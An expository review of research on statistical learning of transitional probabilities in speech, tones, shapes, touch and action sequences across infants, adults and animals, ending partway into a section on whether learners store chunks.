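In real languages, forward and backward conditional probabilities often differ. *Five Ways in Which Computational Modeling Can Help Advance Cognitive Science* gives the example of "ez" in written French, as in *parlez*. Only 3% of the letters that follow "e" are "z", but 84% of the letters that come before "z" are "e". A reader who only predicted forwards would see almost no connection between the two letters.

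Infants can use backward transitional probabilities. In *Learning in reverse*, Pelucchi, Hay and Saffran (2009) played eight-month-olds fluent speech in an unfamiliar natural language. The infants could tell apart test items that differed only in their backward transitional probabilities. *Across space and time* reports a similar result with shapes. Eight-month-olds saw pairs with a high forward transitional probability, pairs with a high backward one, and pairs where both were low. They looked longer at the pairs where both were low, whether the shapes appeared one after another or together in an array.

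For adults, the clearest evidence comes from two experiments with French-speaking students in Dijon, who listened to nine two-syllable words for about eight minutes. In the second experiment, 31 students heard a language in which only the forward probabilities marked the words, and 31 heard one in which only the backward probabilities did. Three of the words occurred 210 times each and the other six 70 times each. As in 1998, the test compared rare words with part-words that had occurred equally often. The values for the backward language show how far apart the experimenters drove the two measures:

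| | Count | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 70 | 70 ÷ 350 = 0.20 | 70 ÷ 70 = 1.00 |
| Part-word | 70 | 70 ÷ 210 = 0.33 | 70 ÷ 350 = 0.20 |

A student who relied on forward probability would have chosen the part-words here, but the students chose the words 61.1% of the time, reliably above chance. Students who heard the forward language scored 66.7%. The experiment shows that adults can use either direction, but the 5.6-point gap has a standard error of almost 7, so it is only weak evidence about which direction they find easier.

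People might manage this without computing two separate probabilities. Mutual information, a standard measure of association, compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if its members were independent:

mutual information = log₂ [P(XY) ÷ (P(X) × P(Y))]

Swapping X and Y in this formula does not change the result, so mutual information has no direction. In both Dijon languages, the quantity inside the brackets is three times as large for the rare words as for the part-words. A learner who tracked only mutual information would therefore pass both tests. Such a learner would also pass the 1998 test, where the pairs in *pabiku* have a mutual information of 4.2 bits each and the pairs in *tudaro* have 2.2 and 3.2. Aslin, Saffran and Newport acknowledged in a note to their paper that their result could not distinguish transitional probability from measures such as mutual information.

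*Forward or Backward?*, a newer experiment by Bernini, Kalashnikova and Magnuson, uses a language of nine two-syllable words in which forward and backward probabilities point to different word boundaries. Within words, the backward probability is 1.0 and the forward probability is 0.33. Across word boundaries, the values are reversed. Words and part-words occur equally often, and the probabilities imply that each contains one syllable three times as common as the other, with the order reversed between words and part-words. Mutual information, like any other measure that ignores order, is therefore the same for both.

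The 55 adults chose the words only 36% of the time, so on average they followed the forward probabilities. (A listener who divides the stream where forward prediction is weakest will find the part-words, so choosing them isn't an error here.) Bernini and colleagues conclude that most people rely more on forward than on backward probability when frequency doesn't help. That goes a little beyond the individual results, because 49% of the participants reliably preferred part-words, 11% reliably preferred words, and the rest were not clearly different from chance. Still, mutual information alone cannot produce a preference when it is the same for both items. Together with the Dijon results, this suggests that adults can use both directions but favour the forward one when the two conflict.

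### The frequency of whole sequences

Matching frequencies shows that a learner can do without frequency cues, but not how much weight the learner gives them when they are available. Endress and Langus (2017), in *Transitional probabilities count more than frequency*, put frequency in conflict with transitional probability by using **phantom words**, sequences that never occurred in the stream although each of their pairwise links did. If the words are the shape sequences ABG, HBC and AJC, then ABC is a phantom word because the viewer has seen A followed by B and B followed by C, but never all three in a row.

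Adults watched 15 minutes of shapes or everyday objects, one per second. Each of six words appeared 50 times. The part-word counts below are approximate and derived from the design.

| | Times the whole sequence occurred | Times its two pairs occurred | Transitional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word (ABG) | 50 | 50 and 50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Phantom word (ABC) | 0 | 50 and 50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
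| Part-word (BCA) | 17 | 50 and 33 | 0.50 and 0.33 |

In the first experiment, 63 people chose words over part-words 58.3% of the time. They chose words over phantom words 45.5% of the time, slightly but significantly less than half. No theory predicts a preference for phantom words, and Endress and Langus suspected that the result arose by chance or from the single random order that all the participants saw. In the second experiment, people also preferred phantom words, which they had never seen, to part-words, which they had.

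The result is strong evidence that people do not simply remember how often whole sequences occurred, but it does not separate transitional probability from joint probability. Every shape occurred 100 times, so each transitional probability is the count of the pair divided by 100. A viewer who counted pairs and ignored conditional probability would have made the same choices. The "frequency" in the title refers to three-shape sequences, and the experiment is better evidence about what people store than about which pairwise statistic they compute.

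When Endress and Langus doubled the exposure, people no longer reliably preferred words or phantom words to part-words. They may have tired after half an hour of shapes, but a theory in which evidence accumulates with exposure predicts that they should have done better. In *Transitional Probabilities Outweigh Frequency of Occurrence in Statistical Learning*, a later study of shapes shown together, Endress (2025) again concluded that probability matters more than frequency.

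*What is learned about fragments in artificial grammar learning?* compares transitional probability with frequency more directly for pairs of elements. Participants studied sequences generated by hidden rules and then estimated how often pairs had occurred. Their estimates were more sensitive to the transitional probabilities than to the frequencies they were asked to estimate, which is hard to explain if people store plain counts.

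Looking back in 2025, Aslin and Saffran hold that later work confirmed the role of transitional probability, but that learners can also use the relative frequency of pairs. The larger problem, in their view, is that a learner could compute an unlimited number of statistics from any stream. They propose that what the learner already knows narrows the search. For example, infants who hear only syllables can track sequences of syllables, and once they have found some words, they can begin to track sequences of words.

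Two measures that rank a pair of items in the same order often give different sizes for the gap between them. The adult data are still too coarse to use this difference to show which measure learners track, and even the advantage for words with high transitional probabilities did not appear in the three replications.

### Estimates that favour recent events

The calculations so far use totals for the entire stream. A listener halfway through has heard only the first half, and may not give all of it equal weight. In 2016 Florent Meyniel, Maxime Maheu and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that people keep running estimates of transitional probabilities in which older events gradually count for less.

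Suppose Y follows X ten times in a row, and then Z follows X five times. Dividing the totals gives a probability of 5/15, or 0.33, that Z follows the next X. Suppose instead that every new occurrence of X shrinks the weight of all earlier ones by a fifth. The five recent Zs then have a combined weight of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36, and the ten older Ys have 1.46. The estimate for Z becomes 3.36 ÷ 4.82, or 0.70. Gradually forgetting older occurrences in this way makes the estimate noisier when the probabilities are stable, but lets it adjust quickly when they change.

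Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene tested the proposal on existing data from sequences of only two items. Even when the order is random, people respond faster to another repetition after a run of repetitions, and faster to another alternation after a run of alternations. A learner who tracked only how often each item occurred would not learn to expect alternation, because A and B are equally common in ABABAB. Tracking only how often the sequence alternated would not make a rare item more surprising than a common one. A learner who tracked transitional probabilities would show both effects. The researchers' model, which tracks these probabilities and has one adjustable number, the rate of forgetting, accounted for reaction times and brain responses from several earlier studies.

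The three researchers later recorded magnetic signals from the brain while people listened to sequences made up of two sounds. Early responses reflected how often each sound had occurred over a long period, and later responses reflected recent transitional probabilities. People therefore seem to track both, but frequency over a longer period.

A typical word-segmentation experiment cannot detect this kind of forgetting. If *bi* always follows *pa*, the estimate for that link remains 1.0 however quickly the listener forgets, because no other syllable has ever followed *pa*. Only the estimates at word boundaries fluctuate. To reveal the forgetting, an experimenter has to give learners different histories or change the statistics partway through. In *Expectancy Learning from Probabilistic Input by Infants*, Romberg and Saffran (2013) gave different histories to 12-month-olds, who watched for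 a target that could appear in one of two places. For some infants it always appeared on the same side at first, and for others it appeared on one side more often than the other. Both groups then saw the same series of trials while a camera recorded where they looked before the target appeared. The infants adjusted their predictions to where the target had just been, especially those whose earlier experience had been less consistent. Because they were predicting locations rather than syllables, the experiment does not test whether infants also weight recent syllables more heavily.

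## Does the same learning happen with tones and pictures?

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) left open whether infants use this kind of learning only for language. *Statistical learning of tone sequences by human infants and adults* (Saffran, Johnson and colleagues, 1999) tested this by replacing the syllables with tones.

### Words made of tones

The researchers built six "tone words", each a fixed sequence of three tones, from eleven pure tones. Because the words had eighteen positions in total, some tones appeared in more than one word, and a tone was not always followed by the same one. In one of the languages, the mean transitional probability was 0.64 within words and 0.14 between words.

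*Implicit Statistical Learning of Language and Music* (Poulin-Charronnat and Tillmann, 2024) reports that the adults, who were not musicians, heard the words in random order for 21 minutes. They then chose between a tone word and either a nonword or a part-word, and picked the tone words more often than chance. Eight-month-olds could also tell tone words from part-words. At both ages, performance with tones was indistinguishable from performance with syllables. The experiment shows that people can find units in a stream without speech. It is weaker evidence that they learn tones and syllables equally well, because a comparison between small groups would detect only a large difference.

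Joshua Hartshorne's group repeated the first adult experiment as part of a project to replicate every adult study of statistical word segmentation. *Replication of Saffran, Johnson, Aslin, & Newport (1999)*, a short summary by Murdock, Savery and colleagues (2017), reports that adults again segmented the tones, but that many of the original paper's other findings did not replicate. In the full results, which the group published in 2019, 77 adults chose correctly 67 to 68% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about a third of the answers.

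As in the replications with syllables, words with high transitional probabilities had little advantage over words with low ones. With tones, this may be partly because some sequences are easier to remember as melodies. Listeners expect small steps in pitch, and after a large leap they expect a small step in the opposite direction. Poulin-Charronnat and Tillmann describe an experiment by Rohrmeier and Cross (2013) in which people had more trouble learning artificial melodies that violated these expectations. A word that fits them could therefore be as easy to learn as one that violates them but has higher transitional probabilities.

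### What counts as an element, and what counts as next

To calculate a transitional probability, a researcher has to decide what the elements are. With tones, there are at least two possibilities. A listener who uses absolute pitch hears particular notes, such as C and then D, while one who uses relative pitch hears the distance between notes, such as a rise of two semitones, and will recognise the same tune when it starts on a different note.

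The same stream has different statistics for these two listeners. Suppose two of its words are C–D–E and F–G–B, and no note belongs to more than one word. For the first listener, D always follows C and G always follows F. For the second, both words begin with a rise of two semitones, but the next rise is two semitones in one word and four in the other, so the links within the words are weaker.

Jenny Saffran and Gregory Griepentrog (2001) tested whether learners use absolute or relative pitch. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Born with the perfect pitch*, infants heard three minutes of continuous bell-like tones, then short segments that matched in relative pitch but differed in absolute pitch. The results suggested that eight-month-olds relied mainly on absolute pitch. Adults given the same kind of test relied mainly on relative pitch. This complicates the 1999 comparison,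 because infants and adults who both recognise the tone words may have learned different things about them.

In contrast, Trehub (1990) had earlier concluded in *Human Infants' Perception of Auditory Patterns* that infants mostly remember the contour of a melody, its pattern of rises and falls, and pay little attention to the pitch of individual notes. The materials may explain the disagreement. Saffran and Griepentrog's stream was not a recognisable tune, and it had no pauses to mark where a phrase began. Infants may use relative pitch when they hear something that resembles music and rely on individual notes otherwise.

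The researcher also has to decide which element counts as next. Sarah Creel, Elissa Newport and Richard Aslin (2004) alternated tones from two series of three-tone groups. If one series contains the groups OPQ and RST, and the other contains uvw and xyz, the stream can begin O u P v Q w R u S v T w. Either u or x comes after O, so the transitional probability between neighbouring tones is 0.5. (Poulin-Charronnat and Tillmann give it as 0.05, but this design has too few tones for that.) Within a group, the tone two places later is perfectly predictable, since P always follows O after one intervening tone.

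When all the tones were similar, adults learned only the weaker links between neighbours, not the stronger links from O to P and from P to Q. Creel, Newport and Aslin then gave one series high notes and the other low notes, and adults learned only the links within each series. A difference in timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes a trumpet from a harp, had the same effect. Listeners tend to hear similar sounds as one stream, and here that grouping determined which tones they treated as neighbours.

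Similarity does not always have so much influence. Tillmann and McAdams (2004) built three-sound groups out of instrumental timbres. In one version, the sounds within a group resembled each other. In another, the last sound of one group resembled the first sound of the next, which should have encouraged listeners to put the boundaries in the wrong places. A third version was neutral. In all three, listeners did better on the test than people who had not heard the stream. The predictive links were always between adjacent sounds, so listeners did not have to skip over any sounds to learn them. In the French speech study, rhythm had led adults to ignore the statistics, so a misleading cue evidently interferes more with learning in some materials than in others.

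### Shapes in the first months of life

Kirkham, Slemmer and Johnson (2002), in *Visual statistical learning in infancy*, asked whether infants can also learn from visual sequences. They tested 48 infants, 16 each at two, five and eight months old. Six coloured shapes appeared one at a time for a second each, growing from 4 to 24 centimetres high to hold the infants' attention. The shapes formed three pairs, such as a turquoise square followed by a blue cross, and the pairs came in random order without pauses. The transitional probability was 1.0 within pairs and 0.33 between them.

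The infants watched until they lost interest, defined as looking for less than half as long over four trials as over the first four, or until they had completed 12 trials. They then saw the familiar sequence alternate with the same shapes in random order. Twelve of the 16 two-month-olds looked longer at the random sequence, as did 11 of the five-month-olds and 12 of the eight-month-olds. A split at least as uneven as this total of 35 out of 48 would occur by chance only two or three times in a thousand.

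The test was easier than it looks because the familiar sequence contained only 12 different transitions between shapes, while the random sequence allowed 30. In the random sequence, any shape could follow any other, but none could repeat immediately.

| Type of transition | Number of types | Transitional probability in the familiar sequence | Transitional probability in the random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
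| Within a pair | 3 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Between pairs | 9 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Absent from the familiar sequence | 18 | 0 | 0.20 |

About 60% of the transitions in the random sequence were therefore new, and an infant could have passed the test by noticing them, as with the nonwords in the first experiment of 1996. Krogh, Vlach and Johnson (2013), in *Statistical Learning Across Development*, add that the infants may have responded to how often shapes occurred together rather than to conditional probability. Kirkham and colleagues cite a follow-up in which eight-month-olds distinguished pairs that occurred equally often. This supports the view that infants track conditional probability at eight months, but it isn't evidence that they do so at two months.

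Kirkham and colleagues found no difference between the ages, and suggested that the mechanism works as soon as infants begin to see. But with 16 infants per age, they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or larger. The procedure could also hide differences in learning speed. Each infant watched until it lost interest, so a slow learner could see more of the sequence than a fast one, and the two-month-olds did look longer overall. Marcovitch and Lewkowicz, who also used growing shapes, found no reliable discrimination at 2.5 months, so the evidence from such young infants is mixed.

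Hermann Bulf and colleagues (2011) used a similar procedure with newborns, who were 38 hours old on average. Krogh and colleagues report that the newborns distinguished a structured sequence from a random one when it contained four shapes, but not when it contained six. Four shapes in two pairs produce only six types of transition, half as many as six shapes in three pairs. Newborns may therefore learn from what they see but have too little memory or attention for the larger set. Comparing structured and random sequences doesn't show which statistic the newborns used. Brain recordings show that newborns also respond to the structure of syllable streams.

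### Touch

Christopher Conway and Morten Christiansen (2005) compared touch with sight and hearing. Adults felt sequences of vibrating pulses on their fingers, saw sequences on a screen or heard sequences of tones. The sequences were short, so the participants did not have to divide a continuous stream. Each sequence followed an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules about which element may follow which. The participants then judged whether new sequences followed the same rules.

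People learned through all three senses, but they learned more from tones than from pictures or touch. They were also better at learning the last part of a sequence when they heard it. A single learning process could produce different overall scores because some elements are harder to perceive or remember. It is less obvious why a single process would give hearing a particular advantage at the end of a sequence.

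### Other species

Other animals can do at least part of this. Petkov and ten Cate (2019), in *Structured Sequence Learning*, review experiments that played cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, the same syllable streams that infants heard in the original 1996 study. The tamarins turned towards nonwords and part-words more than towards words. Like the infants, they could have done this by remembering which syllables occurred together most often, without computing conditional probabilities.

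Rats also distinguished words from the other items, but relied mainly on how often syllables occurred together. Nerve cells in hearing areas of the zebra finch brain responded differently to tone words. In another experiment, finches trained on groups of three song elements recognised the groups better than part-words only if slightly longer silences had separated the groups. Petkov and ten Cate conclude that many species can learn which elements occur together, but that their ability to use drops in transitional probability needs more study. The honeybee results are consistent with this conclusion.

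Animals without language can also learn which sounds go together, so this ability probably didn't evolve for language. But it may work differently across species. Tamarins and infants, for example, might pass the same test by using different statistics.

### One mechanism or several?

The claim that a single mechanism produces these results can mean either that every sense uses the same computation or that every sense relies on the same part of the brain. The senses could share a computation without sharing a brain region, just as two calculators of the same model do the same arithmetic on separate circuits.

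One argument for a shared computation is that the results are similar across materials. Infants and adults pick up simple sequential structure in syllables, tones and shapes, and people also pick it up from touch and from streams of actions. Macaques and humans who learned the same artificial grammar performed similarly whether they heard or saw the sequences. Defays, French and Tillmann (2023) used a computer model, TRACX2, which learns to group elements that repeatedly occur together. The same procedure can account for how people group syllables, images and simple melodies. One procedure could therefore be enough for all three, though this does not show that people use it.

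Hoch and colleagues (2013) found that adults learned better when all the groups in a stream had three elements, whether these were syllables or instrumental timbres. Equal lengths may let listeners anticipate when the next group will begin. If so, the similar results for syllables and timbres may come from a shared sense of timing rather than from the way people learn the links between elements.

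Aslin and Saffran think the learning may be general, but they regard the encoding, or how the brain first represents syllables or shapes, as clearly specific to each domain. Researchers have linked statistical learning to many parts of the brain, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the striatum, which lies deep in the brain. Aslin and Saffran therefore suggest that it may be a process found throughout the brain rather than the work of a dedicated module. Their example of such a process is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between nerve cells after repeated activity. On this view, the general mechanism could be a property shared by nerve cells in many areas.

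Some evidence suggests that each sense has its own statistical learning process. *Statistical learning across cognitive and affective domains*, a 2025 review, cites experiments in which people learned regularities in two senses at once without interference. If both tasks relied on a single process with limited capacity, learning one sequence should have made it harder to learn the other. The review also reports that learning through hearing tends to develop earlier and faster than learning through sight.

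Some evidence suggests that speech may have its own learning mechanisms. Boeve, Möttönen and Smalle (2024), in *Specificity of Motor Contributions to Auditory Statistical Learning*, asked people to whisper or clap while they listened to structured speech. Whispering affected their learning more than clapping did. Both tasks involve movement, so the difference suggests that the system that controls speaking contributes to learning from speech. But melody can also help people learn from speech. In experiments by Schön and colleagues (2008), adults could not tell words from part-words after seven minutes of a spoken language, but could when the syllables were sung and the melody matched the words. When the melody didn't match, they did worse but still better than chance, perhaps because hearing singing kept them more alert.

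Differences between the senses also depend on who is learning. *The Contributions of Statistical Learning to L2 Morphosyntax Processing*, a 2026 paper on Chinese adolescents learning a second language, cites an advantage for hearing among people whose first language uses an alphabet, but Chinese-speaking children did better in some visual conditions. If prior experience can reverse the advantage for hearing, that advantage is poor evidence for a built-in difference between the senses.

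The same paper describes a direct comparison in which people's scores on a visual task did not reliably predict their scores on an auditory one. Noisy tests would produce such weak correlations even if one ability determined both scores, though many researchers see them as evidence for separate abilities. If each test had a reliability of 0.2, the expected correlation between scores would be 0.2, which would usually not be statistically significant in a study of 60 people.

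The tests may also measure different things, because statistical learning may involve several computations and different tests may depend on different ones (Isbilen et al., 2020). People also have expectations from their own language that make some artificial words easier to learn than others, but they have no comparable expectations about the order of abstract shapes. In experiments with unfamiliar shapes and non-verbal sounds, which largely avoid this problem, people's scores on the visual and auditory tasks were highly correlated. This would be hard to explain if the two abilities were completely separate, although general attentiveness could also make the same people do well on both tasks.

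Ram Frost and colleagues have proposed a compromise. *The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning* (2026) summarises it as the view that the senses use the same computational principles but in different brain networks, each limited by what it encodes well. The auditory cortex, for example, is very sensitive to timing but less so to location. Because the proposal can explain both similarities and differences between the senses, it is hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which differences should appear.

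One prediction is that people should learn better from pictures shown side by side than from pictures shown one after another. Lukics and Lukács (2022), in *Modality, presentation, domain and training effects in statistical learning*, tested this with artificial grammars. Young adults learned better from sounds than from pictures shown one at a time, but this advantage disappeared when the pictures in a sequence appeared together. At least part of the gap between hearing and sight therefore comes from showing pictures one at a time, a format that suits sound.

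## How do people divide a stream of actions?

When a woman comes home, an observer sees her get out of the car, climb the steps and open the door. She keeps moving from one act to the next, just as a speaker rarely pauses between words. Yet when researchers ask observers to press a key whenever one act ends and another begins, the observers largely agree on the boundaries. To learn verbs, children need to divide action in a similar way, because a verb such as "climb" names only one part of a continuous movement.

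Everyday action has statistical structure too. Reaching usually comes before grasping, and turning a doorknob before opening a door. But these regularities exist because people have goals, so an observer who recognised the goals could find the boundaries between actions without using the statistics. To tell which of the two observers use, researchers need action sequences that recur but have no purpose.

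### Actions without a purpose

Baldwin, Andersson and colleagues (2008), in *Segmenting dynamic human action via statistical structure*, applied the method of the 1996 word studies to action. They joined twelve short clips of a person handling an object into four three-clip "actions", such as stack–poke–drink and blow–touch–rattle. Each clip made sense alone, but there was no obvious reason to perform the three in that order. The actions appeared in random order in a continuous video, with transitional probabilities of 1.0 within each action and lower between actions.

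Adults watched the video and then had to choose between actions and part-actions, which straddled two actions. They chose the actions more often than chance. In a later experiment with very similar materials, adults chose correctly 67% of the time, close to the 65% reported in 1996 for choosing words over part-words.

As in the first word studies, the actions were also more frequent than the part-actions. Three years later, two of the four researchers matched these frequencies by making two actions twice as common as the other two, as in the 1998 syllable study. Each experiment had 32 participants, and the last two rows of the table come from the same people.

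| Comparison | Length of video | First item chosen | Reliably above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare actions against equally common part-actions | 24 min | 57.8% | no |
| The same, with more exposure | 35 min | 47.3% | no |
| Frequent actions against rare actions | 24 min | 62.1% | yes |
| All actions against all part-actions | 25 min | 67.2% | yes |
| … only the pairs with equal frequencies | 25 min | 54.7% | no |

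The three frequency-matched comparisons average 53%, about one standard error above guessing. The adults noticed how often actions occurred, but as a group they showed no reliable sign of using conditional probability.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that some people do use it. In the last experiment, people who did well on the unmatched pairs also tended to do well on the matched ones, and the better-scoring half of participants chose the action in 70% of the matched pairs. This is weak evidence, because the same sequences appeared in both kinds of pair. People who happened to find a certain part-action familiar would have done badly on both kinds, and those who found it strange would have done well on both, whether or not they had learned any probabilities.

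The null results are also less damaging than they look. As in the 1998 study, the matched part-actions contained a pair twice as common as any pair in the rare actions. Pair frequency therefore favoured the part-action, even though the links within the action were more reliable. People who used both kinds of information could have scored near 50%.

### Marking boundaries while watching

To test whether people notice where an action ends, Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action*, asked them to mark the boundaries directly instead of choosing the more familiar sequence afterwards. 43 students watched 23 minutes of a person handling a bottle, with motions such as twirling it, blowing into it and shaking it near an ear. Four three-part actions each occurred 90 times. The students then watched ten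 minutes of the same actions in a new order and pressed a key whenever they thought one natural unit had ended and another was beginning.

A third of the joins between motions were true boundaries, so random presses would be right 33% of the time. The students' presses were right 48% of the time, and 21 of the 43 students did reliably better than chance. The students also missed more than half of the boundaries. The task was hard because each motion lasted only about a second and a late press could count towards the wrong join.

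In a second experiment, 36 people watched the same videos online, and 41% of their presses were correct. Buchsbaum and colleagues then kept only the joins that unusually many people had marked. Of these, 77% were true boundaries, because people's mistakes fell in different places while their correct presses coincided. The figure rose to 91% when they included only people who had done better than chance, but selecting people by their scores on the same test exaggerates how well people do.

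Viewers may press a key accurately only because the next motion was hard to predict, so even accurate presses do not show that they have stored an action as a unit. In *Statistical learning and memory*, Endress, Slone and Johnson (2020) raise this problem for transitional probabilities in general, since it is unclear what learners remember after using them to divide a sequence.

### Infants

Infants are sensitive to where everyday acts end. According to *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, they seem more surprised when a person pauses in the middle of an act than after completing it. The paper treats this reaction as prediction from statistical learning. But such studies use familiar acts like sweeping, so infants could also be using the person's goal or changes in the movement.

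Roseberry, Richie and colleagues tested infants with arbitrary sequences of hand motions in *Babies Catch a Break* (2011). Twenty infants aged seven to nine months watched a man with a blurred face make one motion every half second for four minutes. The twelve motions formed units of three. At test, the infants saw intact units and part-units that had occurred equally often, but one pair of successive motions in each part-unit had a transitional probability of only 0.5. Fifteen of the 20 infants looked longer at the intact units, mostly in the first third of the test.

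The infants thus passed a frequency-matched test that adults had failed, although the infants saw only about 160 units and the adults saw at least 360. Differences in the materials may explain some of this. A hand motion is simpler than drinking from a bottle, which has a meaning of its own that could make it harder to combine with other motions.

Roseberry and colleagues used the 1998 design, so their part-units also contained an unusually frequent pair. The infants may have looked longer at the intact units because they tracked conditional probability and preferred familiar sequences, or because they counted pairs and preferred novel ones.

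Another problem is that a hand has to travel between motions, and its path may limit which motion can come next. Aimee Stahl and colleagues removed this cue in *Infants segment continuous events using transitional probabilities* (2014). They showed 28 infants of the same age an unfamiliar agent that performed a continuous series of actions with no movements between them. The infants could still tell intact units from less predictable ones. According to Buchsbaum and colleagues, they looked longer at the less predictable ones, which is the opposite of what Roseberry's infants did. Three researchers worked on both studies, so different laboratory practices are unlikely to explain the reversal.

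Eye movements avoid this ambiguity, because an infant who looks at the right place before anything happens there has made a correct prediction. *Meaning-Events*, a 2026 review, reports that when infants and toddlers see certain actions consistently follow one another, they learn the transitional probabilities and look towards the next action before it begins. Similarly, Romberg and Saffran found that 12-month-olds anticipate where a target will appear. Adults also use what they know about goals. In one experiment, participants who did well on a test of statistical learning were especially good at predicting the next action when the people they watched shared a goal.

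### When actions have effects

Unlike syllables, actions usually change something in the world, and an observer can use those effects to find the boundaries between actions. A person who grasps a doorknob, turns it and pushes has probably completed an action when the door opens.

Buchsbaum and colleagues first tested whether statistics alone make a sequence seem like a cause. They told students that certain actions in the bottle video made the bottle play a musical sound, but that the sound was off. After watching, the students rated the recurring actions as more likely to produce the sound than part-actions or sequences that had never occurred. Other students rated the recurring actions as going together better. Eight of the sequences were recurring actions for some students and never occurred for others, and each got a higher average rating from the students for whom it recurred. The students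 evidently saw purpose in arbitrary sequences because the motions kept occurring together.

The next experiment removed statistical cues to which motions belonged together. Four motions appeared in all 24 possible sequences of three, without repeats, about equally often, and one sequence always led to a sound. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated that sequence just under 7 for how likely it was to cause the sound, and the others a little under 2. They also rated its motions as going together better than those in the other sequences, but did not rate it as more familiar. People can therefore pick out a unit of action that cannot be found by measuring how often motions follow one another.

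The last experiment put the two cues in conflict. The video again contained four recurring actions, but the sound followed a part-action. If people first used the statistics to identify the actions and only then looked for a cause, this part-action should have seemed no more coherent than any other.

| | Likely to cause the sound? | Goes together? |
|---|---|---|
| Part-action before the sound | most likely | better than other part-actions |
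| Recurring actions | less likely, but more than other part-actions | no reliable difference from the part-action before the sound |
| Other part-actions | unlikely | worse than either |

Each cue affected both judgements, even the one that the other cue should have settled. Buchsbaum and colleagues explain this with a model of an ideal observer, which works out what the actions are and which of them cause an effect at the same time. The model assumes that people repeat a limited set of actions, that few of these cause any particular effect and that effects rarely occur in the middle of an action. It correctly identified both the recurring actions and the part-action that caused the sound, while versions that handled the two problems separately could not identify both.

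The evidence that people notice causes is stronger than the evidence that causes affect how they divide the stream. Among about 80 participants, the difference in coherence between the part-action before the sound and the other part-actions was only just reliable. These participants all knew that certain sequences made the sound, so some may have taken "goes together" to mean "does something". Key presses would have tested this better, but the experiment with conflicting cues used only ratings.

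### Does an event end where prediction fails?

The best-known explanation of event boundaries is event segmentation theory, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues developed. As *Studying the Developing Brain in Real-World Contexts* describes it, people hold a model of the current event in working memory and use it to predict what they will see next. When the predictions begin to fail, they update the model and perceive a boundary. Evidence for the theory is that people can easily predict what will happen within an event but have trouble predicting what comes after it ends. Readers also divide stories into events, and researchers have compared readers' boundaries with those that language models mark.

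For the artificial actions, this theory and transitional probability put the boundaries in the same places. Within an action, an observer who has learned the bottle video knows which motion comes next, so that motion has a surprisal of 0 bits. After the last motion, any of three actions can begin, so the surprisal of the next motion rises to 1.58 bits. *A computational model of event segmentation from perceptual prediction* used simulations to test whether recurring structure of this kind could teach a system when to update its model of the current event.

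*Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure* (Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reported boundaries that a rise in surprisal cannot explain. The study used 15 abstract pictures in three clusters of five. Each picture was linked to exactly four others, and only linked pictures could follow one another. The three "middle" pictures in each cluster were linked to all the others in their cluster. The two "edge" pictures were linked to the three middle ones and to one edge picture in another cluster, but not to each other.

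In a random walk through these links, each of the four possible next pictures is equally likely, so every transition has a probability of 0.25 and a surprisal of 2 bits, whether it stays within a cluster or crosses to another. A learner who looked for boundaries where transitional probability drops would find none.

Thirty people watched sequences of this kind and pressed a key at natural breaking points. They had not been shown the network or told that it had clusters. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, which summarises the experiment, reports that they pressed significantly more often when the sequence moved from one cluster to another.

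The clusters show up in the probabilities of which picture comes two steps later. A two-step route from one picture to another passes through a picture linked to both and has a probability of 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625.

| Pair of pictures | Chance that the second comes next | Routes in two steps | Chance that it comes two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two middle pictures in a cluster | 0.25 | 3 | 0.19 |
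| A middle and an edge picture in a cluster | 0.25 | 2 | 0.13 |
| The two edge pictures in a cluster | 0 | 3 | 0.19 |
| Linked edge pictures in different clusters | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is clearest in the last two rows. The two edge pictures of a cluster share three neighbours but never follow each other, whereas linked edge pictures from different clusters follow each other but share no neighbours. A learner who noticed which pictures tend to have the same neighbours would group the first pair and separate the second, the reverse of what their transitional probabilities suggest.

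Learners could do this by predicting several steps ahead. In the successor representation, the learner estimates how often each picture will appear in the near future, giving less weight to later appearances. If the second step counts half as much as the first, links within a cluster have a strength of 0.31 or 0.34, while links between clusters remain at 0.25. Looking further ahead widens the gap, because a random walk crosses to another cluster only once in ten steps on average.

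Repetition offers a simpler explanation. Pictures from the current cluster keep coming back, so the first picture from a new cluster is usually one the viewer hasn't seen for a while. To guard against this, some sequences in the experiment were Hamiltonian paths, which show every picture once before any returns. *Process reveals structure* points out that the options narrow as such a path goes on. Once the path has entered a cluster and shown all five of its pictures, the only unseen picture it can move to is in the next cluster. A viewer who kept track of which pictures had appeared could predict that move perfectly, even though it crosses a boundary between clusters.

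Schapiro and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that surprise or uncertainty is the main signal of a boundary. Their argument holds if the learner predicts each picture from the one before. But a learner who has grouped the pictures could be predicting the next cluster instead. In a random walk, the next picture comes from the same cluster 90% of the time, so staying in a cluster has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and crossing to another has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Prediction error could then mark the boundaries, but only once the learner had found the clusters by some other means.

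## Do learners store words or only the links between syllables?

People can often predict what comes next without storing the whole sequence in memory as one unit, called a **chunk**. Endress and colleagues point out that *a* follows *is* about 12% of the time in a large collection of English web pages, but English speakers don't treat *isa* as a word. A listener who prefers *pabiku* to *tudaro* may therefore have stored *pabiku* as a chunk, or may have learned only that *bi* follows *pa* and *ku* follows *bi*. Most of the tests described so far cannot distinguish these possibilities, but some others should.

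| | If learners store chunks | If learners hold only pairwise links |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence that never occurred but has familiar links | less familiar than a word | as familiar as a word |
| Part of a longer word | harder to recognise than a whole word of the same length | just as easy |
| Recall without prompting | whole words | sequences that may start at any syllable |

The prediction about parts of words assumes that chunks compete. In many chunking theories, once a listener has stored *elephant*, they no longer need a separate memory of *eleph*, and it fades.

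### Phantom words

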